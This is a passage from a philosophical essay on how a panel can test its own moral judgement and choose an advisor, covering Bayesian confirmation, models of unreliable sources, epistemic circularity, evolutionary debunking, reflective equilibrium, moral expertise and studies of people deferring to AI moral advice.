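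P(e given T) < P(e given h and T)

so that the hypothesis only has to make the evidence more probable than it would otherwise be. Since P(e given T) is an average over h being true and h being false, this is the same as asking for a likelihood ratio above 1. He also suggested that a stringent test is one that a false hypothesis would probably fail.

The relaxed version shows that a test can have an uncertain outcome without putting the hypothesis at risk. In the worked example, the chosen system might have said no, but a no would not have counted against the values, because a yes was slightly less probable if they were right. Vogel's Roxanne checks her fuel gauge against itself, so her test does not even have an uncertain outcome.

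How much a successful test supports a theory also depends on what other results its rival allowed. Rosenkrantz illustrates this with the phases of Venus. Ptolemy's theory put the centre of the small circle on which Venus moves somewhere on the line through the earth and the sun, which left three broad arrangements possible. Copernicus's theory allowed only one of them, and the telescope showed that it was the actual one. If the three were equally probable under Ptolemy's theory, the observation had a probability of 1/3 under his theory and 1 under Copernicus's, so it favours Copernicus's theory by 3 to 1. By contrast, the theory that an advisor is a mimic predicts that it will give the panel's exact answers. The theory that panel and advisor are both right predicts the match just as precisely, so the match cannot favour one theory over the other.

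It also matters which other results count as alternatives to the evidence. Van Fraassen, restating Glymour's account, defined an alternative to a set of data as another possible set of results for the same quantities. If the panel records only the answers of the system it finally chose, no alternative can include a failure on a selection case, because the panel would then have chosen a different system. Such alternatives are possible if the panel records the answers of every candidate it tested.

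Glymour conceded in *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* that his formal definition was untenable because of counterexamples David Christensen published in 1983, though he thought it an open question whether the fault lay in the details or in the whole idea. He had at first allowed a hypothesis to help in testing itself, but ruled this out after criticism. Under the stricter rule, the panel may use its other beliefs, but not the promise principle itself, to interpret what an advisor does. The need for evidence that could have gone the other way follows from Bayes's rule, so it does not depend on either version of the definition.

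### Sources that are either reliable or random

In the worked example, the panel knows what kinds of advisor there are and in what proportions. Usually, though, people have to estimate a source's reliability while using it to learn about the world. Several philosophers and psychologists have built formal models of this.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled a scientist with an instrument that may not work. With probability r the instrument is fully reliable, and otherwise it is a randomiser that gives a positive report with a fixed probability a, whatever the facts. The scientist uses it to check a consequence of a hypothesis. The consequence holds with probability p if the hypothesis is true and with a lower probability q if it is false. A positive report then has the likelihood ratio

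(rp + (1 − r)a) / (rq + (1 − r)a)

In the paper's numerical example, the prior probability of the hypothesis, r and a are all 1/2, p is 3/4 and q is 1/4. The likelihood ratio is 0.625/0.375, or 5/3, so one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 1/2 to 5/8.

On the question of whether the panel's values are right, a mimic behaves like a randomiser with a = 1. The larger a is, the closer the ratio gets to 1. Bovens and Hartmann assume at first that whether the instrument is reliable is independent of whether the hypothesis is true, which they call plausible as long as one's reasons for trusting the instrument don't depend on the hypothesis. But the panel's reasons do depend on it, because the panel trusts the advisor for agreeing with verdicts that are more likely to be right if the principle is right. Suppose the panel overlooked this and used the 26% chance of having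 a tracker whether or not its values were right. It would calculate a ratio of 0.974/0.767, or about 1.27, and think it had modest support. The correct ratio is 0.98, because the chance of having a tracker drops to 0.4% if the values are wrong.

In the model, further agreement can also lower confidence. A second positive report from the same instrument always makes the hypothesis more probable if it is about the same consequence, but sometimes makes it less probable if it is about a different one. With the illustrative values r = 0.2, a = 0.9, p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, and starting from even odds, the first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 51.3%, and a second about a different consequence lowers it to 50.6%. The scientist had little trust in the instrument and knew that a broken one would nearly always give a positive report, so two positive reports about things that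 were unlikely anyway suggest that it is broken. There is the same reason to suspect an advisor that approves of one surprising opinion after another.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau lists the treatment of unreliable sources as randomisers among this model's limitations. The objection is strong for mimics, because two mimics of the same panel agree on everything, including the panel's mistakes, whereas two broken instruments that produce random readings will often disagree, which reveals that they are unreliable. Somebody who treated the mimics as independent randomisers would therefore give their agreement far too much weight.

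### Judging a source by whether it agrees with you

People also adjust their trust in a source according to what it tells them. If a stranger tells you that the earth is flat, you may become very slightly more inclined to believe it, but you will mostly become less inclined to believe the stranger. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this belief-based updating and contrasts it with outcome-based updating, in which one compares a source's reports with what turned out to be true, as manufacturers can do with pregnancy tests. It cites *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that people do adjust their trust by how well a message fits their beliefs. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their view of a source's reliability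 and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of this revision.

The philosopher Erik Olsson gave belief-based updating a mathematical form. Let P be your probability for a claim and T your estimate of the chance that the source reports the truth. If the source asserts the claim, your new probability is

TP / (TP + (1 − T)(1 − P))

You also revise your trust in the source. For each possible reliability x from 0 to 1, you multiply the weight you give it by xP + (1 − x)(1 − P), then rescale the weights so they add up to 1. If you already believe the claim, high reliabilities gain weight when the source agrees with you and lose weight when it disagrees.

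Suppose you are 80% confident in the promise principle and your average trust in an advisor is 2/3, with each level of reliability weighted in proportion to its size. If the advisor says yes, your confidence rises to 89% and your trust to 72%. If it says no, your confidence falls to 67% and your trust to 58%. Each yes makes the next one count for more, though your only reason to trust the advisor more is that it agreed with you. The order of the answers also matters. A yes followed by a no leaves your confidence at 75%, and a no followed by a yes leaves it at 74%, whereas someone who kept their trust fixed would return to 80% either way.

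Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test whether this way of judging sources leads to accurate beliefs. In each run, an agent received ten reports about one claim from a single source. The researchers varied how often the source was right and how often the claim was true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Some agents started with trust of about 0.66 and adjusted it by Olsson's rule, while others kept it at 0.66 throughout. The researchers scored each agent by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth, and compared both kinds with an ideal agent that knew the source's real reliability.

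Agents that adjusted their trust in the source did about as well as agents that didn't, and slightly worse when the source was right more often than not. Neither kind coped with a source that was usually wrong, even though Olsson's rule allows an agent to conclude that a source is systematically wrong. An agent that starts with some trust and no opinion will believe a consistent liar's early reports, then count the later ones as confirmation that the liar is reliable.

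The results were better when the agents started with accurate background knowledge of how often claims of that kind were true. Agents that adjusted their trust then did somewhat better than those that did not, though their errors stayed large over much of the range. Merdes (2018) describes the simulation code in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* and sums up the strategy as failing systematically under unfavourable conditions but having an advantage when background knowledge is accurate enough. A panel that is mostly right about promises can therefore gain something by judging advisors on their agreement with it, but the panel was trying to find out whether it is right.

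The calculation is more complicated in groups. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents that occasionally received evidence about a true claim and could tell their neighbours what they believed once they were confident enough. For comparison, each network had a set of "shadow" agents that received the same evidence but never communicated. They ran the simulation 100 times at each of four levels of reliability (0.33, 0.66, 0.80 and 0.90), with 50 steps per run.

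At the three reliability levels above one half, agents that communicated moved towards the truth faster than their isolated counterparts. Among those that communicated, agents that adjusted their trust were ahead at first, but agents with fixed trust later caught up and, at a reliability of 0.66, visibly overtook them. At a reliability of 0.33, average beliefs moved away from the truth. In some runs, the agents that adjusted their trust split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs, although none had any motive to reach a particular conclusion. Once an agent's trust in a source falls below one half, it treats the source's disagreement as evidence for its own view, so further argument drives their beliefs further apart.

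The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that an isolated agent with fixed trust should eventually do best if its evidence is right more often than not. It learns slowly, but its beliefs don't affect how it weighs new evidence, so it keeps moving towards the truth while some of the networks stay stuck. They did not run the simulation long enough to see this happen.

Trust can also develop without reasoning about anybody's track record. *The emergent basis of expert trust* describes simulated agents that acquire trust in expertise through simple learning from their interactions. Presumably this works only where trusting an inaccurate source leads to worse results than trusting an accurate one. If the panel's only feedback is whether its advisor agrees with it, it will learn to trust an advisor that mimics its judgements.

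## Deciding whether reliance on one's own judgement is a fault

A panel that trusts an advisor for agreeing with it is using its own moral judgement as the measure. It could defend this by saying that everyone has to do something similar, since we check what we see by looking again and check our reasoning by reasoning more. If that is acceptable for eyesight, it is hard to see why it should be a fault in ethics.

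Alston gives the best support for this reply. He called a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from the source itself, and he thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. For example, we rely on perception when we argue that it must be reliable because it lets us predict and control events, or because different observers usually agree. We find out whether a prediction came true by looking, and whether observers agree by listening to them. Alston admitted that he had not examined every possible argument. Still, if moral judgement is basic too, the panel's inability to certify it without using it is a limitation that ethics shares with sources of belief we ordinarily trust.

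### Being justified without proving it

Alston's view that a circular argument can still justify its conclusion depends on the difference between being justified in a belief and justifying it by argument. Suppose a belief about your surroundings is justified when you base it on how things look to you and have no overriding reason to think otherwise. Then you can be justified in the belief without first establishing that your eyesight is reliable.

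Some philosophers, such as Laurence BonJour, also require you to be justified in thinking that beliefs of this kind are generally true. Alston replied that if the original condition is not enough by itself, the enlarged one should not be enough either. You would also need a justified belief that beliefs meeting the enlarged condition are reliable, and so on forever. The demand has to stop somewhere, and he saw no reason not to stop at the original condition.

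He conceded that nobody can have what he called full reflective justification, which requires an argument for every premise, including the premises of those arguments. Anyone who tries soon has to assume that the senses are reliable in order to argue that they are. He compared justifying beliefs to tying things down with rope. You can tie down any particular thing as securely as you like, but you can't also tie down the rope, and the rope that holds that rope. This limit applies to all beliefs, so it is no special objection to moral ones.

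The same idea applies fairly easily to ethics. A moral judgement might be justified when someone bases it on how a case strikes them after careful thought and has no overriding reason to think otherwise. The panel could then be justified in its ten verdicts without any proof that it judges promises well. But it must also have no overriding reason to think otherwise, and it asked for a second opinion because it knew that intelligent people disagree with it.

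### When the source is already in doubt

Michael Bergmann, who also defends some circular reasoning, held that relying on a source to support its own reliability is benign if the person neither doubts the source nor ought to. By doubt he meant serious doubt, in which someone thinks the source is untrustworthy or suspends judgement about it. *Against epistemic circularity* (Bondy, 2011) repeats his example of a juror who has doubts about a witness named Hank. A second juror mentions having overheard Hank claim to be trustworthy, and the first juror announces that this settles the matter. For Bergmann, relying on Hank is malignant in this case because the juror already doubted him.

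This explains why the juror gains nothing. If you come to doubt your colour vision, you are no longer justified in believing that the tomato is red, so you can't use that belief to restore your trust in your colour vision. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), which discusses Bergmann's view as a defence of common sense, reports that he conceded this but thought it mattered little, because people don't have such doubts about their faculties. That is plausible for eyesight, but many people do doubt their judgement on hard moral questions. Bergmann also included doubts that someone *ought* to have, so a panel can't make its reliance on its own judgement benign by being complacent.

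Bondy thinks that circular arguments for a source's reliability never justify their conclusion, even when nobody doubts that the source is reliable. Someone who gazes into crystal balls can give an argument of the same form as the argument for eyesight, and cannot tell from the argument which of the two is the good one. Bondy relies on a principle adapted from Stephen Wykstra: evidence gives you a reason to believe a claim only if you can reasonably think that the evidence would probably be different if the claim were false. If you have a bad cold, milk that smells fine to you is no reason to think it is fresh, because sour milk would smell the same (a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms of the previous section).

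Bondy set aside Bergmann's argument that any non-sceptic who accepts some beliefs without inference must accept some circularity. The panel can accept Bondy's objection that its verdicts don't prove its own reliability and still be justified in those verdicts, but it can't cite them as a successful test of itself.

### Knowledge that comes too easily

Bergmann's distinction has trouble with Vogel's driver. Roxanne doesn't doubt her fuel gauge, and neither does anybody else. She has simply never checked it. Suppose the gauge happens to be excellent. She then forms her beliefs about the tank by a reliable process, and the same goes for her beliefs about what the gauge reads. Inferring a general rule from many instances is reliable too. On the theory called reliabilism, which makes justification and knowledge depend on the reliability of the process behind a belief, Roxanne now knows that the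 gauge works, although she never looked in the tank. Vogel called this bootstrapping and concluded that reliabilism must be wrong. (Glymour had used the same word for scientific tests, but his condition would rule out Roxanne's.)

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stewart Cohen argued that the problem is much wider, because knowledge of reliability is too easy to get on any theory that lets a source give you knowledge before you know the source is reliable. In his example, a father and son are looking at a red table in a shop, and the son worries that it might be a white table under red lighting. The father replies that it looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights, but this should not satisfy the son.

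Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn from it threatens to leave us with no knowledge at all. They would need a second source to establish that the first is reliable, and a third to establish that the second is. Since people have only so many sources, they would eventually come back to one they had already used. James Van Cleve pointed out that it doesn't help to say that knowledge comes from how well all of a person's beliefs fit together. Roxanne would still go through the same steps, and the only difference would be that she came to know her premises and her conclusion at the same moment.

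The panel could acquire easy moral knowledge in Roxanne's way. Each of its ten verdicts on promises seemed right to the panel, and it believes that each was right. It concludes that it has a perfect record on promises, but it would have concluded the same if all ten verdicts had been wrong.

Michael Titelbaum suggested in 2010 that the fault in such cases is conducting a *no-lose investigation*, one that can support a hypothesis but cannot undermine it. Roxanne could never have found a mismatch, because she took the level of the tank from the gauge. Someone who looks again at a goldfinch could still find that it is a greenfinch. So relying on the source being tested does not always make a check worthless.

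Suppose the panel judges its ten cases again a month later, without notes and with the details disguised. If it reverses four verdicts, it has learned that its judgement is inconsistent. This test relies entirely on the panel's own judgement, but the panel can still fail it. If it repeats all ten verdicts, it has some evidence against random error but none against a steady bias in favour of promises. A utilitarian panel would presumably repeat its own verdicts just as consistently. Alvin Goldman similarly pointed out that if our eyes erred at random, we would form a mass of conflicting beliefs and notice, but we would not notice if they misled us systematically.

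Titelbaum's condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient. An inquiry that could not have gone against the promise principle gives it no support. But as the example of trackers and mimics showed, a bad result also has to be more likely if the principle is wrong than if it is right.

Other philosophers have tried to separate good self-checks from bad ones. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* calls it dogmatic to trust a witness solely because he says he is reliable, but benign to assess him critically from a rich body of his testimony, presumably in part because a long story gives him many chances to contradict himself. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with qualifications, that if a source is open to question, relying on what it says about itself is no worse than relying on what it says about anything else. If so, asking Hank about himself is a mistake mostly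 because we shouldn't yet rely on him about anything.

### An evolutionary reason for doubt

So far the panel's only reason for doubt is that other people disagree. Some philosophers think there is also a reason to doubt everybody's moral judgement. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. According to an *evolutionary debunking argument*, learning that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs undermines them in the same way.

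Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" of 2006 is the best-known version, directed at moral realists, who think that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as looking after their children and returning favours. Street asked realists how this influence is related to the moral truths. If they are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led us to the truth. If they are related, the obvious suggestion is that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors do better. Street thought biology offers a simpler explanation, which is that ancestors who felt bound to return favours would have got more help from others whatever the moral truths were.

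People who felt bound by their promises probably benefited in the same way. If that fully explains the panel's conviction, the panel would hold it whether or not the principle is right. But it may be only part of the explanation, because selection could have given people a general respect for promises without determining what they think about a margin of one unit of good. Upbringing and argument may matter more there.

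Street rejected realism and argued that moral truths depend on our attitudes, rather than concluding that nothing is right or wrong. Dale and Saad warn that this view does not remove every evolutionary reason for doubt. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would still accept after reflecting with full information. If someone who learned why humans evolved to dislike waste would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong, then evidence about evolution would be evidence against that belief, even though morality depends on attitudes.

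Other debunking arguments are more selective. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, and Joshua Greene has argued that it counts against moral views like Ross's more than against utilitarian ones. A selective argument is a more practical threat to the panel, since the panel's utilitarian neighbours can use it without undermining their own position. It is also easier to deal with, because the panel can reconsider what it thinks about promises using moral judgements that the argument doesn't affect.

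### Answering the doubt with a moral premise

Realists have tried to explain how natural selection could have led people towards moral truth without our ancestors detecting it. David Enoch proposed that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, so if survival is good, much of what they came to value really was good. Their beliefs and the moral truths then match without either having caused the other. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* reply because a third thing, here the link with survival, explains the match. Other versions start from different premises, such as Knut Skarsaune's claim that pleasure is usually good or Erik Wielenberg's claim about which creatures have rights.

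Street objected that replies of this kind beg the question. The realist was supposed to explain why we should trust beliefs such as "survival is good" after learning where they came from, but the explanation starts by assuming that one of them is true. It is as if you learned that a pill had made you believe baobabs are native to Australia, and you replied that they are native to Australia, so the pill is a reliable guide to trees.

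Defenders answer that by this standard nobody could vindicate perception either. Biologists explain why eyesight is fairly accurate by saying that animals that misjudged the distance to a cliff were more likely to fall, but biologists know about cliffs and animals through their own senses. Katia Vavova added in 2014 that if the debunker makes us set aside every moral belief, we no longer have any idea what morality is like, so we can't say that evolution probably led us away from it. If we may keep some moral beliefs, we can use them to work out how badly evolution misled us, and we may find that it didn't mislead us much.

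This answer works against anyone who demands a defence of morality that uses no moral premises, because that person would have to give up trusting perception on the same grounds. But the two cases differ. In the biologists' explanation, accurate animals survived because there was a cliff, whereas in Enoch's, our ancestors would have come to value survival even if it were worthless. Creatures that had evolved to care only about their own kin could also make his argument, with "the survival of one's kin is the only good" as the premise, and conclude that evolution had led them to the truth. The argument can show that realism is compatible with evolution, which is much of what Enoch needed, but not which of two evolved moralities is right.

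Suppose the panel argues that cooperation is good, and that evolution made people respect promises because this helped them cooperate. A utilitarian can accept both claims, but they support keeping promises only to the extent that this helps people cooperate, and in Ross's example the utilitarian has already counted that benefit. To defend keeping the promise when breaking it would produce one more unit of good, the panel would need the premise that promises matter apart from their effects, which is what it wanted to establish.

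### Choosing values for AI

The same difficulty affects people who have to choose values for AI systems. Dale and Saad consider an *ambitious* debunking argument, according to which evolution has left all our values deeply and irremediably mistaken. A developer who took this seriously might avoid giving an AI any human values directly, and instead tell it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, or to promote what a virtuous person would promote, or to promote whatever values a fair procedure would select. Dale and Saad point out that this doesn't escape the argument, because somebody still has to make the normative judgement that the chosen criterion is the right one.

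A panel might stop looking for an advisor that agrees with it about promises and look for the most impartial one instead. This would help if the panel had reason to doubt only its views on promises, but not if it had reason to doubt all its moral judgements, which include its belief that impartiality matters.

Dale and Saad don't endorse the ambitious argument. They think arguments against all our values at once are arguably the least plausible kind, and that it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. But an unsound argument can still matter. They imagine an engineer whose values are correct, but whose evidence misleadingly indicates that evolution has debunked them. They find it intuitive that she should not simply build those values into her system.

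Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which acts only when its members largely agree. To test it, they suggest inventing data that seem to show that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to any moral facts, then asking the parliament to vote on killing a hypothetical person for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes if it refuses. The researchers would mark this test by their own belief that the killing is wrong, which is closely tied to the belief the data seem to discredit. They can rely on their belief here because they know they made the data up. If the data were real, they would need some reason to think that the parliament was wrong, and not their marking scheme.

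### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers would say that the panel should think harder, usually by the method of *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic: we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, and change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept. Rawls applied it to justice. The panel would compare its principle with its verdicts on cases, revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until they fit. In Norman Daniels's wide version, it would also consider rival moral theories and relevant facts about psychology and society.

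A fit between our judgements and our principles does not by itself show that the result is true. Ross and Moore could each reach an equilibrium and still disagree about the 1,001 units. Richard Brandt complained that if we have no reason to believe the judgements we start with, making them coherent only reshuffles our prejudices. Alston noticed a related problem for anyone who thinks justification is only a matter of coherence. They would have to show that the beliefs in a coherent system are likely to be true, and could do so only by showing that this claim also belongs to a coherent system.

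Coherence among judgements adds support beyond that of a single judgement only if the judgements are better than chance and their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose five of the panel's judgements all support the promise principle, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)^5, or about 7.6. If all five come from the same upbringing and are right or wrong together, the ratio is 1.5, the same as for one judgement. If each is only as reliable as a coin toss, the ratio is 1 however many there are.

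Defenders of the method mostly accept this, but they reply that considered judgements have some credibility from the start, because people make them calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. They add that scientists also revise theories and observations in light of each other. Daniels admitted that we can explain why observations deserve some initial trust and have no comparable explanation for moral judgements, but he thought it too early to conclude that none is possible. T. M. Scanlon argued that the apparent alternatives are illusory, since anyone who recommends a different starting point has to judge it a good one.

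Street's argument bears on this method too. We test moral judgements against other moral judgements, so if evolution has distorted all of them in the same direction, we won't discover it by reflection. Scarfone (2018), in *The Trouble About Moral Facts*, argues that reflective equilibrium is circular at a critical point. He also rejects its main rivals, and concludes that even if there are moral facts, we are in no position to know them. He denies that this scepticism extends to our theories of knowledge and evidence, so he would not accept that it applies to every subject.

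Reflective equilibrium can at least lead a panel to reject a belief it started with, so it is not a no-lose investigation. A panel that begins with the promise principle may abandon it after finding that it conflicts with several verdicts the panel is less willing to give up. The method can correct a mistake that conflicts with the panel's other beliefs, but it can't be expected to correct one that affects all of them. An advisor chosen for sharing those beliefs is unlikely to correct it either.

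### A rule for relying on oneself

Relying on your own judgement to choose or check an advisor is not a fault unless you have a specific reason to distrust it on that kind of question. If you do, the check has to rest on judgements or facts that the reason doesn't affect. Either way, agreement with your judgement is evidence that you are right only if being wrong would have made the check more likely to go against you.

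Disagreement from well-informed people can be a specific reason to doubt your own judgement, if you can't point to any fault in their thinking apart from the disagreement. So can a personal stake in the answer, or an explanation of your conviction that would hold whether or not the conviction was true. The mere possibility of error is not a specific reason, because if it were, nobody could start thinking about anything.

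Under this rule, the panel may reject an advisor that would let someone die in an accident to keep a trivial appointment. Ross and the utilitarians agree about that case, so their dispute gives the panel no reason to doubt its verdict. The panel may not reject an advisor for breaking the promise to gain one extra unit of good and then cite the remaining advisors' approval against the utilitarians. If the panel comes to doubt all its moral judgements, it has none left that the rule allows it to check an advisor with. It can still decide that it is surer that cruelty is wrong than of any premise in the debunking argument, but it has to decide this without relying on advisors.

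## Choosing an advisor on moral questions

A panel that doubts all its moral judgements badly needs a moral advisor but has no judgement it can rely on to choose one. Some philosophers think everybody who needs moral advice is in roughly this position.

### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral advice is useless to the people who need it. He defined a moral expert as someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice, and he accepted that such people may exist and can recognise one another. But other people can't recognise them. Someone who knows nothing about cars can still tell whether a mechanic has got the engine to start, but it takes moral judgement to tell sound moral advice from bad. Asking for the expert's reasons doesn't help, because assessing those reasons takes the same judgement. Cholbi called this the *credentials problem*. He also thought that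 experts don't need other experts, so the only people who could pick out a good moral advisor wouldn't need one.

His later work makes the problem harder for the panel. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that a moral expert has to know the correct moral theory and use it when giving advice, so if utilitarianism is correct, only a utilitarian can be a moral expert. The panel wanted to ask the advisors whether Ross or the utilitarians were right, but it would have to know that already to tell which advisors were experts. Physics may be easier, because physicists with rival theories can make the same predictions, and people can trust those predictions without knowing whose theory is true. But people tend to consult a moral expert about cases where the verdict itself is in dispute.

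Sarah McGrath observed that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam to show whose moral judgement is good and whose is not. Even a short-sighted patient can accept the result of an eye exam, because they can walk up to the chart and see which letters they got wrong. The panel and its utilitarian neighbours have no such way to check their answers, so each side would mark the other's by its own verdicts.

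### Cognitive islands

These problems arise in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls *cognitive islands*, fields in which only someone who is already competent can tell who else is. Such a field must be subtle, meaning that it has no test of expertise whose result an ordinary adult could read, and isolated, meaning that it has no links to other fields that do have such a test.

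Axe-throwing is not subtle, since anyone can see whether the axe hit the target. Particle physics is subtle, because most people can't tell a good result from nonsense, but it is not isolated. Nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. (The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this kind of link indirect calibration.)

Nguyen thinks morality and art are likely islands, though he doesn't try to prove it. An immoral person would not recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on the results of ethics. Both conditions come in degrees, so he suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for a near-island such as high finance before the mortgage crash, which outsiders could check only with great difficulty.

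Some moral advice is easier to check than the rest. If an advisor tells you to keep a promise because your friend is relying on it, you can ask your friend whether that's true. But if two people agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a promise outweighs one extra unit of good, you have no similar way to find out who is right.

### People who need only some help

Cholbi divides people into complete novices, who can't find an expert, and experts, who don't need one. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice, and that even experts make mistakes. He has plenty of musical training but still regularly asks other trained musicians for advice. He describes several cases in which someone with partial moral competence uses it to choose an advisor.

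In one example, your friend Samantha nearly always reaches the same moral conclusions as you, but in moments rather than a month. A student who has plagiarised claims not to have understood how citation works, and you have to decide today whether to report it. Samantha would give the student another chance, so you do. This answers Cholbi, because you are competent and still have a use for her advice. But it doesn't require much of Samantha, since a perfect mimic of your own slow deliberation would serve you just as well.

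In another case, your spouse has said something hurtful and you aren't sure whether you are overreacting. You describe the conversation to your friend Jenny, whose judgement you respect, and she agrees that the remark was malicious. Nguyen thinks most people see themselves less clearly than they see others, and that good friends correct this. He counts their silence as slight evidence that you have done nothing wrong. All this depends on Jenny being willing to tell you when you are overreacting, so agreement from a friend who always takes your side isn't evidence that you are right.

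Cholbi answers cases of this kind with the example of a lawyer who hires another lawyer because she is too close to her own case. He says she is not an expert relying on an expert, because her expertise is less dependable there. Perhaps you are likewise a novice about your own marriage. But if so, some novices can still find good advisors, by using what they know about other people's marriages.

### Testing the blind spot

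Nguyen's most important case for the panel concerns a *blind spot*. In it, you are morally perceptive in general but often miss racial insensitivity, perhaps because you grew up among people of one race. You have hurt people with jokes you thought were harmless. Your friend Jed judges well on the questions you can assess, so when he says your Halloween costume is insensitive, you believe him, even though you don't see the problem yourself.

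This works only if an advisor's competence on topics you can judge carries over to the one you can't. Nguyen takes the case's plausibility as a sign that it does. But Cholbi says that moral expertise may be confined to one area, such as war or corporate accounting, and that an expert's advice elsewhere may be no better than the average person's. Your own competence doesn't carry over in this case, since you judge well in general but badly about race. If you picked Jed because he judges most things as you do, he may well judge badly about race too, especially if he grew up in the same town.

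Suppose a person without the blind spot objects to 90% of insensitive costumes and 10% of harmless ones, while a person with it objects to 10% of each.

| Chance that Jed shares your blind spot | Likelihood ratio of an objection, in favour of "insensitive" | Likelihood ratio of an approval, in favour of "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 3.4 | 1.4 |

An advisor you chose for being like you probably shares your blind spots. Its approval therefore tells you very little, but its objections are still fairly good evidence, and they are the more useful part of its advice as long as you don't drop it for objecting.

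Nguyen's description of the case contains another risk. You wouldn't trust just anybody about race, because you think plenty of people are oversensitive or humourless. But whether somebody is oversensitive about race is something you judge badly, so you may be turning away the people who could correct you. It would be safer to rely on the hurt feelings that first revealed your blind spot. If the jokes Jed warns you about are the ones that later upset people, you have some reason to trust him that doesn't depend on your own sense of what is offensive. The panel has no comparable evidence about the choice between 1,000 and 1,001 units of good.

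### Recognising someone better than yourself

Judging advisors by agreement also seems to limit how highly you can rate them. Nguyen calls this the *agreement problem*. If you score people by how often they agree with you, a perfect score makes someone your equal, and nobody can do better. When such a person agrees with an opinion you already hold, their agreement isn't independent support for it, because you trusted them for thinking as you do. If they disagree, you should think less of them, at least on this question. You could then use advisors only on questions where you had no opinion.

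Nguyen answers that you can also consider how an agreement came about. In his *challenger* case, your academic advisor Scott keeps attacking your considered views with new arguments. You usually find his arguments better than your reasons were, so you change your mind and end up agreeing with him. You have a reason to rate Scott above yourself, because you are nearly always the one who changes position and your earlier view often looks naive in retrospect.

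In the *explainer* case, you have strong intuitions about particular situations but can't explain why they differ from one situation to the next. Judith shares your intuitions and explains them far better than you can. Nguyen infers that she understands them more deeply. But a good speechwriter can do the same for a politician whose views are wrong, so Judith's skill is evidence that she understands your outlook, not that your outlook is right. An advisor that gives the panel an elegant justification of the promise principle may likewise understand only the panel's outlook.

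People can also recognise a better judge without checking for agreement. In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar (2021) notes that people often postpone a hard moral decision to gather information, compare similar cases, check themselves for bias and talk to others. They expect to judge better afterwards, although they don't yet know what they will decide. Moral philosophers have done more of this work than most people, and they have training in argument and colleagues who criticise them, so Lohmar concludes that they are more reliable than the average person.

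A panel could choose an advisor based on how well prepared the advisor is, without consulting the panel's own verdicts on promises. But Ross and Moore disagreed even though both were about as well prepared as anybody could be. An advisor who is better than average can also still be unreliable if the average is bad enough. Lohmar grants this, and assumes that ordinary people do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions.

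People do not always prefer the advisor that agrees with them most. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. In one, you have to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued kindness above achievement, the advisors replied as follows:

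- One recommended the party, because being there shows that you care.
- One recommended the party, because it shows competence and helps your reputation.
- One recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself.

In 40% of cases, participants said they would rather ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the other option. They chose the advisor that matched both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. When they later picked advisors for new tasks, without seeing replies first, no advisor had a clear lead. They also became less willing to use any advisor as its role grew. They refused all three in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them.

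The favourite resembles Nguyen's challenger, since it argues from your own values for a conclusion they don't obviously support. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire without checking what the person would have decided, so some participants may have already agreed with the "opposing" advice. The choices were also hypothetical, and the study didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

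### When the advisor is persuasive

Scott's record counts in his favour only if you changed your mind because his arguments were better. Recent experiments with AI suggest that people often change their minds for other reasons.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas. In one, which is close to the panel's, you have agreed to sell your laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote four sentences of advice for each option. In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas, which the researchers attributed either to the AI or to a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the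 AI, but the source made no detectable difference to their answers.

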